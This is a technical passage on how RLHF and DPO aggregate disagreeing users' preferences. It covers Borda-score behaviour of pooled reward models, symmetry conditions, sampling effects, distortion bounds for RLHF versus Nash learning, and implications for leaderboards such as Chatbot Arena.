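The pooled probability is more informative if disagreement is symmetric. Each type's reward difference is d_u = d̄ + e_u, where d̄ is the average difference and e_u is the type's deviation from it. Disagreement is symmetric if deviations of e and −e are equally common for every e. Aouad and colleagues show that under symmetry, the response that wins most of the comparisons in a pair also has the higher average reward.

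To prove this, match each person whose deviation is e with a person whose deviation is −e. Their chances of picking y sum to σ(d̄ + e) + σ(d̄ − e). Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), this equals

1 + σ(e + d̄) − σ(e − d̄).

If d̄ is positive, e + d̄ is larger than e − d̄. Since σ is increasing, the sum is greater than 1, so the two people pick y more than half the time on average. The same holds for every matched pair, so the pooled probability is above one half. If d̄ is negative, it is below one half, and if d̄ is zero, it is exactly one half.

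When there are two equally common types of user, the condition always holds for a given pair of responses, because the types' deviations from the average are equal and opposite. The example from Procaccia and colleagues therefore could not have reversed the ranking. The condition also holds in the Gaussian mixed logit, economists' standard model of varied tastes, in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and the weights follow a bell curve across the population.

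The reward differences have to be symmetric, and symmetry in each response's rewards separately is not enough. Aouad and colleagues state their general assumption as symmetry in each response's rewards, but their proof uses symmetry in the differences. Suppose three equally common types of user have rewards of −1.7, 0.3 and 2.3 for response y, and 0, 2 and −2, respectively, for response z. Each response's rewards are symmetric around their average, and y's average is 0.3 higher. But the reward differences are −1.7, −1.7 and 4.3, so y wins only 43% of comparisons. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Aouad and colleagues assume that people's weights are jointly symmetric, which rules out such cases.

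Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved that standard training ranks all the responses correctly under a narrower condition. People's deviations from the average reward must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. Independence is unrealistic for language models, since somebody who likes one warm reply more than most people do will probably like the next one more too. Symmetry allows for such correlation, and for some responses being more divisive than others, but it guarantees only that the majority is right about each pair.

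Even under symmetry, the pooled probability doesn't determine the size of the average difference. If everybody prefers y to z by 1, y wins 73% of comparisons. If half the people prefer y by 5.86 and the other half prefer z by 0.14, y also wins 73%, but the average difference is 2.86. Both populations are symmetric, but their optimal policies under the KL penalty are different.

Symmetry fails when a small group has much more at stake than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to most of them but matters a great deal to the few who need the money. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 6. Mentioning it raises average utility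 by 0.4 but wins only 41% of comparisons.

If people always picked the response with the higher reward, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, the 80% would outvote the 20% however slight the nuisance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who hardly care choose almost at random, so the majority can outvote a minority with more at stake only if it cares enough to choose fairly consistently. If mentioning the grant lowered the reward for the 80% by only 0.2, the response mentioning it would win 56% of comparisons.

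In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users prefer a response by 0.5 in reward, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The majority's preference is strong enough for the response to win 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.6 lower than the alternative's.

A developer cannot tell from the pooled probability for a pair whether preferences are symmetric. The probability is one half if everybody is indifferent, but also if 67.6% of users gain 1 unit of reward and 32.4% lose 4. The subject of the prompt gives some indication of whether symmetry is likely. People who disagree about the length of a summary probably care about it to a similar degree on both sides. Disagreement is more likely to be lopsided when a response contains medical advice, mentions financial aid or insults a particular group, because a few people then have far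 more to gain or lose than the rest.

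## What training on pooled data maximises instead

With enough data, standard training on pooled comparisons produces a reward function that ranks responses by Borda score, the average probability that a response beats an alternative drawn from the dataset. The score is named after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The ranking may not put the response with the highest average reward first, because pooled comparisons cannot determine which response that is.

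### Why the pooled reward follows Borda scores

Write s(y) for the pooled reward of response y, and D(y) for the share of sampled responses to a prompt that are y. Suppose each comparison draws two responses independently from D and a random user chooses between them. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the s that maximises

sum over y and z of D(y) · D(z) · P(y over z) · log σ(s(y) − s(z)).

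At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each s(y) is zero, which gives

sum over z of D(z) · σ(s(y) − s(z)) = sum over z of D(z) · P(y over z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, and the left-hand side is the Borda score that the pooled reward predicts. (A response counts as beating itself half the time, which adds the same amount to both sides.) The fit therefore matches every Borda score even when it mispredicts individual pairs. In the earlier example of warm, neutral and curt replies, the pooled reward underestimates how often the warm reply beats the neutral one and overestimates how often it beats the curt one, and the two errors cancel.

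The left-hand side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, because every response is compared with the same alternatives. So a response with a higher Borda score has a higher pooled reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for data that sample all pairs equally often, and showed that it still holds if the developer penalises large rewards.

Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO. DPO uses the policy in place of a separate reward function, so s(y) becomes λ · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and the rest of the argument is unchanged. DPO therefore multiplies the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor. That response may still be rare if the reference policy rarely produced it. Identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, directly uses the Borda score as its objective.

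Both proofs assume that the reward function or policy can take any form, whereas a real network has to generalise from the pairs in its training data. They also assume that the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently. If some responses are mostly compared with particular others, the left-hand side is no longer the same function for every response, and the pooled reward need not follow the Borda score.

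### What the Borda score measures

The Borda score is itself an average over users:

Borda score of y = sum over types u of w_u · [sum over z of D(z) · σ(r_u(y) − r_u(z))].

The bracketed term is the probability that a person of type u picks y over a random alternative. If people chose without noise, it would be y's percentile in that person's ranking of the alternatives, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The average reward adds up how much people like a response, while the Borda score adds up how often they prefer it to an alternative. The two give the same ranking if everyone has the same reward function.

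Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. Above 0.8, its utility is twice its number for half of the population and zero for the other half, so the average utility still equals the number. The reward function they fitted followed the Borda score closely and differed from the average utility. Option 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's.

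The Borda ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In another of their examples, 60% of people have utilities of 10, 3 and 2 for options a, b and c, 30% have 0, 3 and 2, and 10% have 0, 1 and 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. If people always pick the option they like better, a beats each of the others 60% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, so every majority agrees with the averages. But the Borda scores are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, because b's large margin over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. This error depends on people choosing reliably. If their choices instead followed a Bradley-Terry model with these utilities as rewards, a would score 0.60 and b 0.51.

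The Borda ranking comes from fitting one Bradley-Terry reward function to the pooled data, not from pooling itself. A developer could instead apply another rule, such as Copeland's, which scores each option by the number of majority contests it wins minus the number it loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled preference probabilities are enough to apply this rule, and it would choose option a in their example.

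### The sampled alternatives can change the ranking

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses are in the dataset, but its average reward does not. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of user and three responses. The first type has rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second has 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 has the highest average whatever the dataset contains.

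The Borda scores depend on three pooled probabilities. Response 2 beats response 1 with probability 0.502, response 1 beats response 3 with probability 0.575, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.520. Because response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, its score rises faster as response 3 becomes more common. The table shows the scores when responses 1 and 2 share the remaining probability equally.

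| Sampling share of response 3 | Borda score of response 1 | Borda score of response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5005 | 0.5014 |
| 0.04 | 0.5020 | 0.5018 |
| 0.33 | 0.5243 | 0.5075 |

Raising the share from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses the order, but the margins are tiny. At 0.04, response 1 leads by about 0.00015, and a developer would need around a hundred million comparisons to detect the lead. The pooled rewards differ by about 0.0006, so at λ = 1 with an even reference policy, DPO would produce the two responses almost equally often, whereas the average policy would produce response 2 about 1.65 times as often as response 1. In this example, the near-tie in pooled reward is a more serious failure than the reversed order, because the two responses' average rewards differ by 0.5.

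Another of their examples, with a wider margin, keeps the first two responses but replaces the third with one that has a reward of 2 for both types, so it is neither type's favourite. With only the first two responses in the data, response 2 wins narrowly. If the dataset samples all three equally often, the Borda scores of the first two are 0.62 and 0.55, and response 1 wins comfortably. The first type likes response 2 even less than the new response, and the second type likes it much more. But the strength of the second type's preference for response 2 barely affects its Borda score, because the probability of picking a response can't exceed 100%.

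The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. If people with the rewards in the table chose more noisily, so that a reward difference of 2 affected their choices only as much as a difference of 1 did before, the Borda scores of responses 1 and 2 under equal sampling would be 0.513 and 0.523. Response 2 would then be ahead, as it is in average reward. Noisier choices bring the two rankings into agreement here because the choice probabilities then lie on a straighter part of the logistic curve.

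Shirali and colleagues stress that the dependence on sampling remains even with unlimited comparisons that cover every response. In practice, a model usually generates the alternatives, so two developers who survey the same users about the same prompts could train towards different answers if they use different models. A model that often paraphrases one mediocre reply would have the same effect as a larger share for response 3.

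### Does pooled training favour the middle?

Shirali and colleagues describe another drawback, which they call "mediocrity promotion". Three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

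The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda score. The margin is again small. At λ = 1, with a reference policy that produces each length a third of the time, DPO would produce medium summaries 34% of the time and the average policy 26%. As λ shrinks, DPO moves towards writing only medium summaries, while the average policy splits its output between short and long ones.

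A developer might well think medium is the better choice. It gives every type a reward of 1, whereas a short or long summary gives one type 4 and the other two 0. Two of the three types also prefer medium to short, and two prefer it to long. Type A's reward of 4 for long only means that people of that type pick long over medium 95% of the time, which is weak evidence that they care three times as much about that choice as people of type C do about theirs.

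Relying on this result is risky because pooled training does not always favour compromises. In the earlier example of feedback on a draft, the strongest preferences were for the balanced reply, which each type liked much better than the other type's favourite. Pooled training discounts strong preferences, so it undervalued that reply. In the summary example, the strongest preferences are for the extremes, so the same discount helps the medium summary. A developer who wants compromises should choose an objective that rewards them.

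Shirali and colleagues reproduced the bias towards the middle by training policies in a small simulation. The 40 prompts and 40 responses were positions on a circle, and three types of user most liked responses at offsets of −10, 0 and 10 from the prompt, respectively. The average reward was highest near the two outer offsets, but a policy trained with DPO on a large set of pooled comparisons favoured responses near offset 0. Its ranking of responses largely matched their Borda scores.

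### How much each user counts

While Borda scores describe how the pooled reward ranks responses, Aouad and colleagues describe the same bias by how much each user contributes to that reward. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The list of weights θ_u describes the tastes of users of type u, and X is the difference in features between two responses. A user of type u picks the first response with probability σ(X · θ_u).

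Standard training looks for a single list θ that fits everybody's choices. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero now gives

average of X · σ(X · θ) = sum over types u of w_u · (average of X · σ(X · θ_u)),

where the averages run over the pairs in the dataset. Suppose X follows a bell curve centred on zero, with covariance matrix C. A standard identity, Stein's lemma, then says that the average of X · σ(X · θ) equals C · θ times the average of σ′(X · θ). Apply it to both sides and cancel C. What remains is Aouad and colleagues' Proposition 1:

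θ is proportional to the sum over types u of w_u · k_u · θ_u, where k_u = average of σ′(X · θ_u).

The average reward would weight each type by w_u alone, and nobody chose the extra weight k_u. Since σ′(t) = σ(t) · (1 − σ(t)), k_u measures how unpredictable the type's choices are. It equals 0.25 for users who are equally likely to choose either response and approaches zero for users who almost always make the same choice. Users with consistent preferences therefore get less weight than undecided ones.

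Suppose warmth is the only feature, and the differences in warmth between replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two users both like warmth, but one gives it a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 5. When one reply is warmer by one unit, the first user picks it 73% of the time and the second picks it more than 99% of the time.

| Strength of preference | Factor k_u | Contribution (k_u times strength) |
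|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.376 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.399 |

The second user's preference is five times as strong as the first user's, but their factor is little more than a third as large, so they contribute 1.8 times as much to the pooled estimate instead of five times.

People with very strong preferences keep a fixed amount of influence, however strong those preferences become. The table shows that k_u shrinks towards zero in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference, so k_u multiplied by that strength levels off at about 0.4. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that, in the limit, the users who care most are ignored. For these users, pooled training comes close to the equal-variance normalisation discussed earlier, which gives everybody's rewards the same spread. People with weak preferences count at nearly full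 strength.

A fixed amount of influence can still be too little to prevent a reversal. If 80% of users like warmth with strength 1 and 20% dislike it with strength 5, the average weight on warmth is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so colder replies have the higher average reward. But the pooled estimate is proportional to 0.8 × 0.207 − 0.2 × 0.376 ≈ 0.09, so training on pooled data makes replies warmer.

The factors also depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. If the pairs differed in warmth by only a tenth as much, even users with strong preferences would often waver. The factors for strengths 1 and 5 would then be almost equal, at 0.249 and 0.236, and the pooled estimate would have the right sign. The formula is exact under the bell-curve assumption, which real pairs of responses will not satisfy precisely. But the discount does not depend on that assumption, because it arises from the fact that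 choice probabilities cannot go beyond 0 or 1.

Aouad and colleagues measured the resulting error in a simulation where GPT-4o-mini played the 200 survey-based personas. They fitted a list of 2,880 feature weights to each persona's stated preferences and treated the average of these lists as the truth. Standard training on pooled choices produced a list that pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, but the two lists disagreed about which response was better in only about one in eight of nearly 44,000 pairs. Some of the error is probably sampling noise, since even a large dataset gives imperfect estimates of 2,880 weights.

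### How often it matters in survey data

The worked examples above show that rankings can depend on the sampled alternatives. To find out how often they do, Shirali and colleagues used opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They took 1,519 questions with at least three possible answers from 19 surveys, and treated each question as a prompt and its answers as a model's possible responses. They sorted respondents into user types by political leaning.

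Shirali and colleagues calculated each group's rewards from how often its members chose each answer, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model for more than two options. If 40% of a group chose one answer and 20% chose another, the first answer's reward is higher by log 2, or 0.69. From these rewards, they could calculate Borda scores for any set of sampling probabilities. For each question, they looked for the smallest departure from equal sampling that would swap two answers in the Borda ranking while keeping every answer in the data. They measured the departure by total variation distance, the amount of sampling probability that has to move from some answers to others.

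A change in sampling could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). In half of the affected cases, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough. Shirali and colleagues call this distance modest, but for a question with four answers at equal shares of 0.25, it could mean almost removing one answer from the dataset. A dataset built from one model's outputs could easily be that uneven. The search was also for the most damaging change, which a developer would produce only by bad luck. For the other 80% of questions, no sampling shares could have changed the ranking.

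One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a vehicle. Of the respondents, 45% were Republicans or leaned Republican, 48% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 7% had no leaning. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. It was the first choice of the Republican group and the second choice of people with no leaning. Moving 0.2 of the sampling probability changed which answer had the highest Borda score.

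Shirali and colleagues picked this question to illustrate a discrepancy, but report that the Borda ranking matched the average-reward ranking for most questions. They suggest that the political groups often answered so similarly that a single reward function would have described them well. The analysis may also understate disagreement, because each person answered a question only once. If half of a group chose one answer and half chose another, the method treats every member as indifferent between the two.

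Shirali and colleagues inferred all these rewards from survey answers and did not train a model on them. The survey results therefore show how the Borda formula behaves with realistic patterns of opinion, but not how closely a trained language model would follow it.

### What happens in trained language models

Two experiments with language models provide some evidence. In the first, Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public dataset of chatbot conversations with the choices of three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and mid-length text respectively. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on the pooled choices. The resulting reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, while the policy trained with DPO did so for only 67.4%. In theory the two methods rank responses identically, so the gap must come from how well each one learned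 and generalised. For DPO, at least, ordinary training error caused more disagreement with the average reward than the use of Borda scores did.

In the second, Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled two instructions to raters instead of two groups of people. Half of the comparisons favoured the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, with no record of which was which. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel part of the data because the prompts would otherwise have revealed which instruction applied. They tested reward models on 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe response and one harmful response. A reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 4% of cases, one trained only on helpfulness in 52%, and the pooled model in 25%.

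They attribute the pooled model's failures to Borda aggregation, under which an answer can be helpful enough to make up for being harmful. But averaging the two rewards also allows this, and the experiment did not compare the pooled model with an average of the other two. It shows that pooling can hide an important conflict, but not that the average reward would have handled it better.

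## How much average reward can be lost

Pooled training can rank the wrong response first, but this loses little average utility if the responses are almost equally good. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. For a given population of users, they divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a method produces from unlimited data. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it achieves only half of it for some population.

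In their model, utilities v lie between 0 and 1 and every user has the same choice sharpness b, so average utility ranks responses in the same order as average reward, and no user's rewards for two responses can differ by more than b. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues that errors can be arbitrarily large relies on rewards of unlimited size, so it does not rule out a finite guarantee here.

### Two straight lines around a curve

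If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with utility differences, pooled probabilities would reveal average utilities directly. The logistic curve is not straight, but between 0 and b it stays between two straight lines:

½ + ℓ · t ≤ σ(t) ≤ ½ + t/4, where ℓ = (σ(b) − ½) / b.

The upper line is the tangent at zero. The lower line joins the curve's value at 0 to its value at b. For negative t the two lines swap places. Since utilities are never negative and ℓ is at most ¼, both cases give the same bound on any user's chance of picking y over z:

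σ(b · (v(y) − v(z))) − ½ ≤ b · (v(y)/4 − ℓ · v(z)).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over users simply replaces each utility by its average, written v̄:

P(y over z) − ½ ≤ b · (v̄(y)/4 − ℓ · v̄(z)).

Now suppose y wins at least half of its pooled comparisons with z. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so v̄(z) is at most 1/(4ℓ) times v̄(y). Call this factor K:

K = 1/(4ℓ) = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

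A response that wins half of its comparisons with a rival can therefore have a lower average reward than that rival, but not by more than a factor of K.

| Choice sharpness b | Chance of picking the worst response over the best | K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 |

For large b, K is close to b/2. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably because someone who always chooses the response they prefer reveals only the order of their preferences. Voting theorists usually assume such noiseless choices, under which the Borda rule has infinite distortion and even the best randomised rules have a distortion that grows with the number of options. K, by contrast, does not depend on the number of responses.

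### Why no method can do better

Take b = 5 and a large set of responses, including A. Suppose 19.9% of users value A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80.1% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group almost always picks A, and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins 0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.5 of its comparisons. Each user values the other responses equally, so those responses also win half of their comparisons. But A's average utility is 0.199, about 2.5 times the others' average of 0.080.

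If each user makes only one comparison, the dataset is a series of fair coin tosses. It would look the same if any other response had A's role, so no method can do better than guessing which response is A. With m responses, a method must give at least one a probability of 1/m or less, and that one might be A. With 100 responses, the method loses a factor of 2.45. Adding responses and lowering the value for the second group below 0.1 can bring the loss arbitrarily close to K. Brodkey and colleagues show that the limit holds even if the developer chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

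A second comparison from each user would help in this example. If users compared A with two of the other responses, 31% would pick A both times, compared with 25% if their choices were independent coin tosses. But many methods don't use such patterns. Gölz and colleagues change the population slightly so that A narrowly loses to every other response. They prove that the same limit then applies to any method, including RLHF, that gives such a loser a probability of at most 1/m, no matter how many comparisons each user makes.

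### A method that attains the bound

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats training as a game instead of fitting a reward function. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and a random user picks the winner. Each player tries to win as often as possible. Because the game is symmetric, some policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, and Nash learning looks for that policy. If majority preferences form a cycle in which every response loses to some other response, the policy has to randomize among responses.

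The proof that Nash learning's distortion is at most K takes two lines. Let π_N be the Nash policy and π_best the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Since π_best is one of the opponents that π_N has to withstand,

0 ≤ [average of P(y over z) − ½, with y from π_N and z from π_best] ≤ b · (v̄(π_N)/4 − ℓ · v̄(π_best)).

Rearranging gives v̄(π_best) ≤ K · v̄(π_N). The first inequality follows from the definition of the Nash policy, and the second from the straight-line bound. The argument holds regardless of which responses appear most often in the dataset's comparisons, as long as every pair appears sometimes.

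A policy is permitted here if its KL divergence from the reference policy stays below a fixed limit. Developers normally use a penalty instead, but Gölz and colleagues show that a policy trained with a penalty is also the best one under a limit equal to its own divergence. Penalised Nash learning therefore guarantees that no policy at least as close to the reference policy is more than K times as good as the one it produces. This guarantee is weak if the penalty is strong, because a policy identical to the reference policy would be compared only with itself.

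### What standard training guarantees

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most K² by using the straight-line bound twice. That response wins at least half of its comparisons with the dataset's responses, so their average utility is at most K times its own. Its Borda score is also at least as high as that of the best response, and comparing both with the dataset's responses introduces a second factor of K.

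They also find populations in which RLHF does worse than K. Both RLHF columns in this table apply when there is no KL limit, and the true worst case lies between their values.

| b | Nash learning | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. For large b, the lower bound for both approaches b, about twice K.

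An example adapted from their proof, with b = 5, shows how RLHF can lose more than K:

| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.7% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 80.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.044 |

Users prefer B to A, and C to B, in 50.05% of comparisons. If 99% of the responses in the dataset are B, C has the highest Borda score, so RLHF chooses C, which is 3.4 times worse than A. Users prefer A to C in 54% of direct comparisons, but the dataset rarely includes these comparisons. Nash learning gives them full weight. Its policy would produce B about 98% of the time, which is 1.4 times worse than A.

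### The exponential loss

With a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for a small minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for everybody else | 1/b | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the dataset | tiny | tiny | nearly all |
| Share of the reference policy's output | almost half | almost half | nearly none |

The minority makes up 10/(10 + e^b) of the population, which is roughly 10 · e^(−b) when b is large. (The proof sketch in the main text of the paper gives the order as e^b, without the minus sign, but the full proof has the right fraction.)

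Let b = 10, so that the minority is 0.045% of users. C is by far the best response, but the reference policy almost never produces it, and the KL limit stops training from changing that. The limit does let training move all the probability to A or all of it to B. A is the better choice of the two because its average utility is 0.1, which is 220 times B's 0.00045.

RLHF chooses B. Almost every comparison that involves A or B is against C, and both lose nearly all of them. B wins 5.0 comparisons in 10,000, mostly because of the minority, and A wins 3.5. B therefore has the higher Borda score and the higher pooled reward, although 73% of users would pick A over B. A single reward function cannot fit all three pairs, and it fits worst for A and B, the only pair that matters for the policy, because the dataset contains so few comparisons between them.

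In general, A is e^b/(10b) times as good as B, so the loss grows exponentially in b. At b = 5 this ratio is only 3.0, but the proof uses a larger minority than it needs to. If C made up 99.9% of the dataset, a minority of 2.3% would be enough to mislead RLHF at b = 5, and A would be 8.5 times as good as B.

The construction also needs C to be extraordinarily rare in the reference policy's output. In the full proof, where the KL limit is 1, if the reference policy produced C once in 10^16 responses, RLHF at b = 10 would produce it about 2% of the time, because C's pooled reward is so high. Those responses would provide far more reward than B does, and the loss would shrink from 220-fold to less than threefold. A probability of 10^(−16) is ordinary for one particular long text but very low for a whole kind of response that nearly everybody likes.

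### A chain of small majorities

RLHF's distortion is unbounded if the dataset pairs responses selectively, even without a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues imagine three equally common types of user and a long chain of responses. The first response is worth 1/3 to everybody. Each later response reduces to zero the utility of the type that had the most under the previous response, and gives each of the other two types slightly less than half of what that type lost. Because the logistic curve flattens out, the one large loss counts for less than the two smaller gains.

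With b = 5, the second, third and fourth responses beat their predecessors in 51%, 52% and 55% of comparisons, but the average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325, 0.305 and 0.265, and approaches zero as the chain continues. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the pooled reward rises at every step, so RLHF chooses the last and worst response. Users would easily see the difference if they compared the last response with the first. Nash learning's guarantee still holds here because it uses every pair's win rate, however rare the pair is.

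### The 2026 reply

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF against the exponential result, and shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the paper that presented that result. It studies RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off fitted rewards beyond a fixed limit. Some developers limit rewards for other reasons. For example, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) caps the reward with a logistic curve to keep training stable.

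Oko and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution that generated the compared responses and the reference policy. Suppose the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any response is bounded by R. In what they call a representative regime of KL penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF is then of order b · R, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order b, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

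The three-response case shows why matching helps. If the dataset came from the reference policy, nearly all comparisons would be between A and B. A would win 73% of them at b = 10, and RLHF would choose A.

This shows that disagreement among users does not by itself cause an exponential loss. It also means developers can reduce the loss by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. Ouyang and colleagues did roughly this for OpenAI's early instruction-following models. A developer who runs DPO on a public dataset of other models' responses may have a large mismatch between those responses and the ones their own model produces.

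The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss under mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But for long texts, R can become large even without a striking difference between the models. If the model behind the dataset gave each word of a 300-word response a probability 10% higher than the reference policy did, the log ratio for the whole response would be 300 × log 1.1, or about 29. A guarantee of order 29b rules out an exponential loss when b is large, but it rules out very little at b = 5.

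"Of order b" also leaves out a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for unclipped RLHF, which is about twice K for large b, applies even when the distributions match. In the chain of small majorities, the problem comes from which responses the dataset pairs with each other, not from mismatch. The reference policy there produces every response equally often, and the dataset contains nearly all of them equally often.

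Both distortion papers concern responses. A dataset's prompts can also differ from the prompts users send. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats this difference as a separate source of error.

### What a worst-case ratio tells a developer

The strength of the guarantees depends on b. Gölz and colleagues suggest that in 1% of cases, a user might pick the worst possible response over the best one. That gives b = log 99, or about 4.6, and K = 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. If the figure were 10%, b would be 2.2 and K 1.37, and if it were 0.1%, b would be 6.9 and K 3.46.

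Error rates are an unreliable way to estimate b because people also make mistakes unrelated to utility. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they pick the worse response at least 5% of the time, however strong their preferences are. A developer who ignored this would estimate b at 2.9 or less, even if the true value were 10. The estimate also depends on what counts as the worst possible response. Almost nobody would choose gibberish over a good answer, so including gibberish makes b larger.

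The ratio is a poor measure of how much utility users lose. In the example with 19.9% of users, the loss was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority valued the other responses at 0.01 instead of 0.1, a minority of 2.5% would keep all the comparisons even. The ratio would rise to 2.53, but the loss would fall to 0.015. If the majority valued them at 0.35 and the minority were 42%, the ratio would be only 2.0, but the loss would be 0.21. The ratio is closest to its worst value when almost all users get almost no utility from any response.

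Ratios also depend on where the utility scale sets zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the original example wouldn't change anyone's choices, but A would be worth 1.199 and the others 1.080, so the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.11. A developer who quotes a distortion figure is therefore assuming that the worst response has zero utility.

Worst cases tend to involve extreme preferences. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) proves that in the classical setting, where people submit rankings and each person's utilities sum to one, there is always a worst case in which everyone values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. Real users are less extreme, and further assumptions about them can give better guarantees. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies utilities that are weighted sums of an option's features. Its bounds depend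 on the number of features but not on the number of options or voters. It also gives algorithms that minimise distortion for the votes actually cast, which is closer to a developer's problem than minimising it for the worst possible dataset.

Agreement between users also limits the loss. Brodkey and colleagues apply the straight-line bound to how far each response falls short of a user's own favourite. Across the whole population, Nash learning therefore loses at most K − 1 times the gap between the average reward people would get from their own favourites and the average reward they get from the best single policy. If b = 5, people's own favourites are worth 0.80 on average, and the best single policy is worth 0.75, then Nash learning achieves at least 0.67. The worst-case factor alone would guarantee only 0.30.

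The bounds are more useful to a developer for choosing between methods than for predicting losses. They identify skewed sampling and selective pairing as dangers for RLHF, and a developer can check for both. They do not show that Nash learning will serve users better on an ordinary dataset, where RLHF may lose very little.

### Leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, lets users enter a prompt, shows them responses from two anonymous models, and asks which is better. It fits one Bradley-Terry model to all users' votes and ranks the language models by their fitted scores. This is the same calculation as fitting a pooled reward, with language models in place of responses, so Gölz and colleagues' results for RLHF without a KL limit carry over. If b is 4.6 and the site pairs models independently, the top-ranked model could be about 3.1 times worse on average than another model on the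 list, but no more than 5.5 times worse.

Disagreement here includes differences between tasks as well as between people. Suppose b = 5 and one model's responses are better than another's by 0.1 for 85% of votes, perhaps because they are friendlier, but fail completely for the other 15% and are worse by 1. The model wins 53% of the votes although its average utility is 0.065 lower, so a user who needs working code has good reason to disregard its win rate.

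When two models' responses differ only slightly in utility on every prompt, the probability of a vote for either model is nearly linear in that difference, so the ranking is more trustworthy. At b = 5, a utility difference of 0.2 is a reward difference of 1, where the logistic curve is only 2 percentage points below its tangent at zero. Leaderboards are therefore most likely to mislead when models have different strengths or when some occasionally fail badly.

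The loss also depends on which models are paired. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and that for some patterns of pairing the loss has no limit. Their chain is an extreme case that real models are unlikely to resemble, but it gives operators a reason to include some comparisons between models far apart in the ranking. Gölz and colleagues also ask whether other voting rules, such as Copeland's rule or maximal lotteries, would be more robust. Maximal lotteries, which Nash learning follows when there is no KL limit, would keep the factor K, but they give each model a probability instead of a rank, and many models would get zero.

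## Ways to recover the average reward

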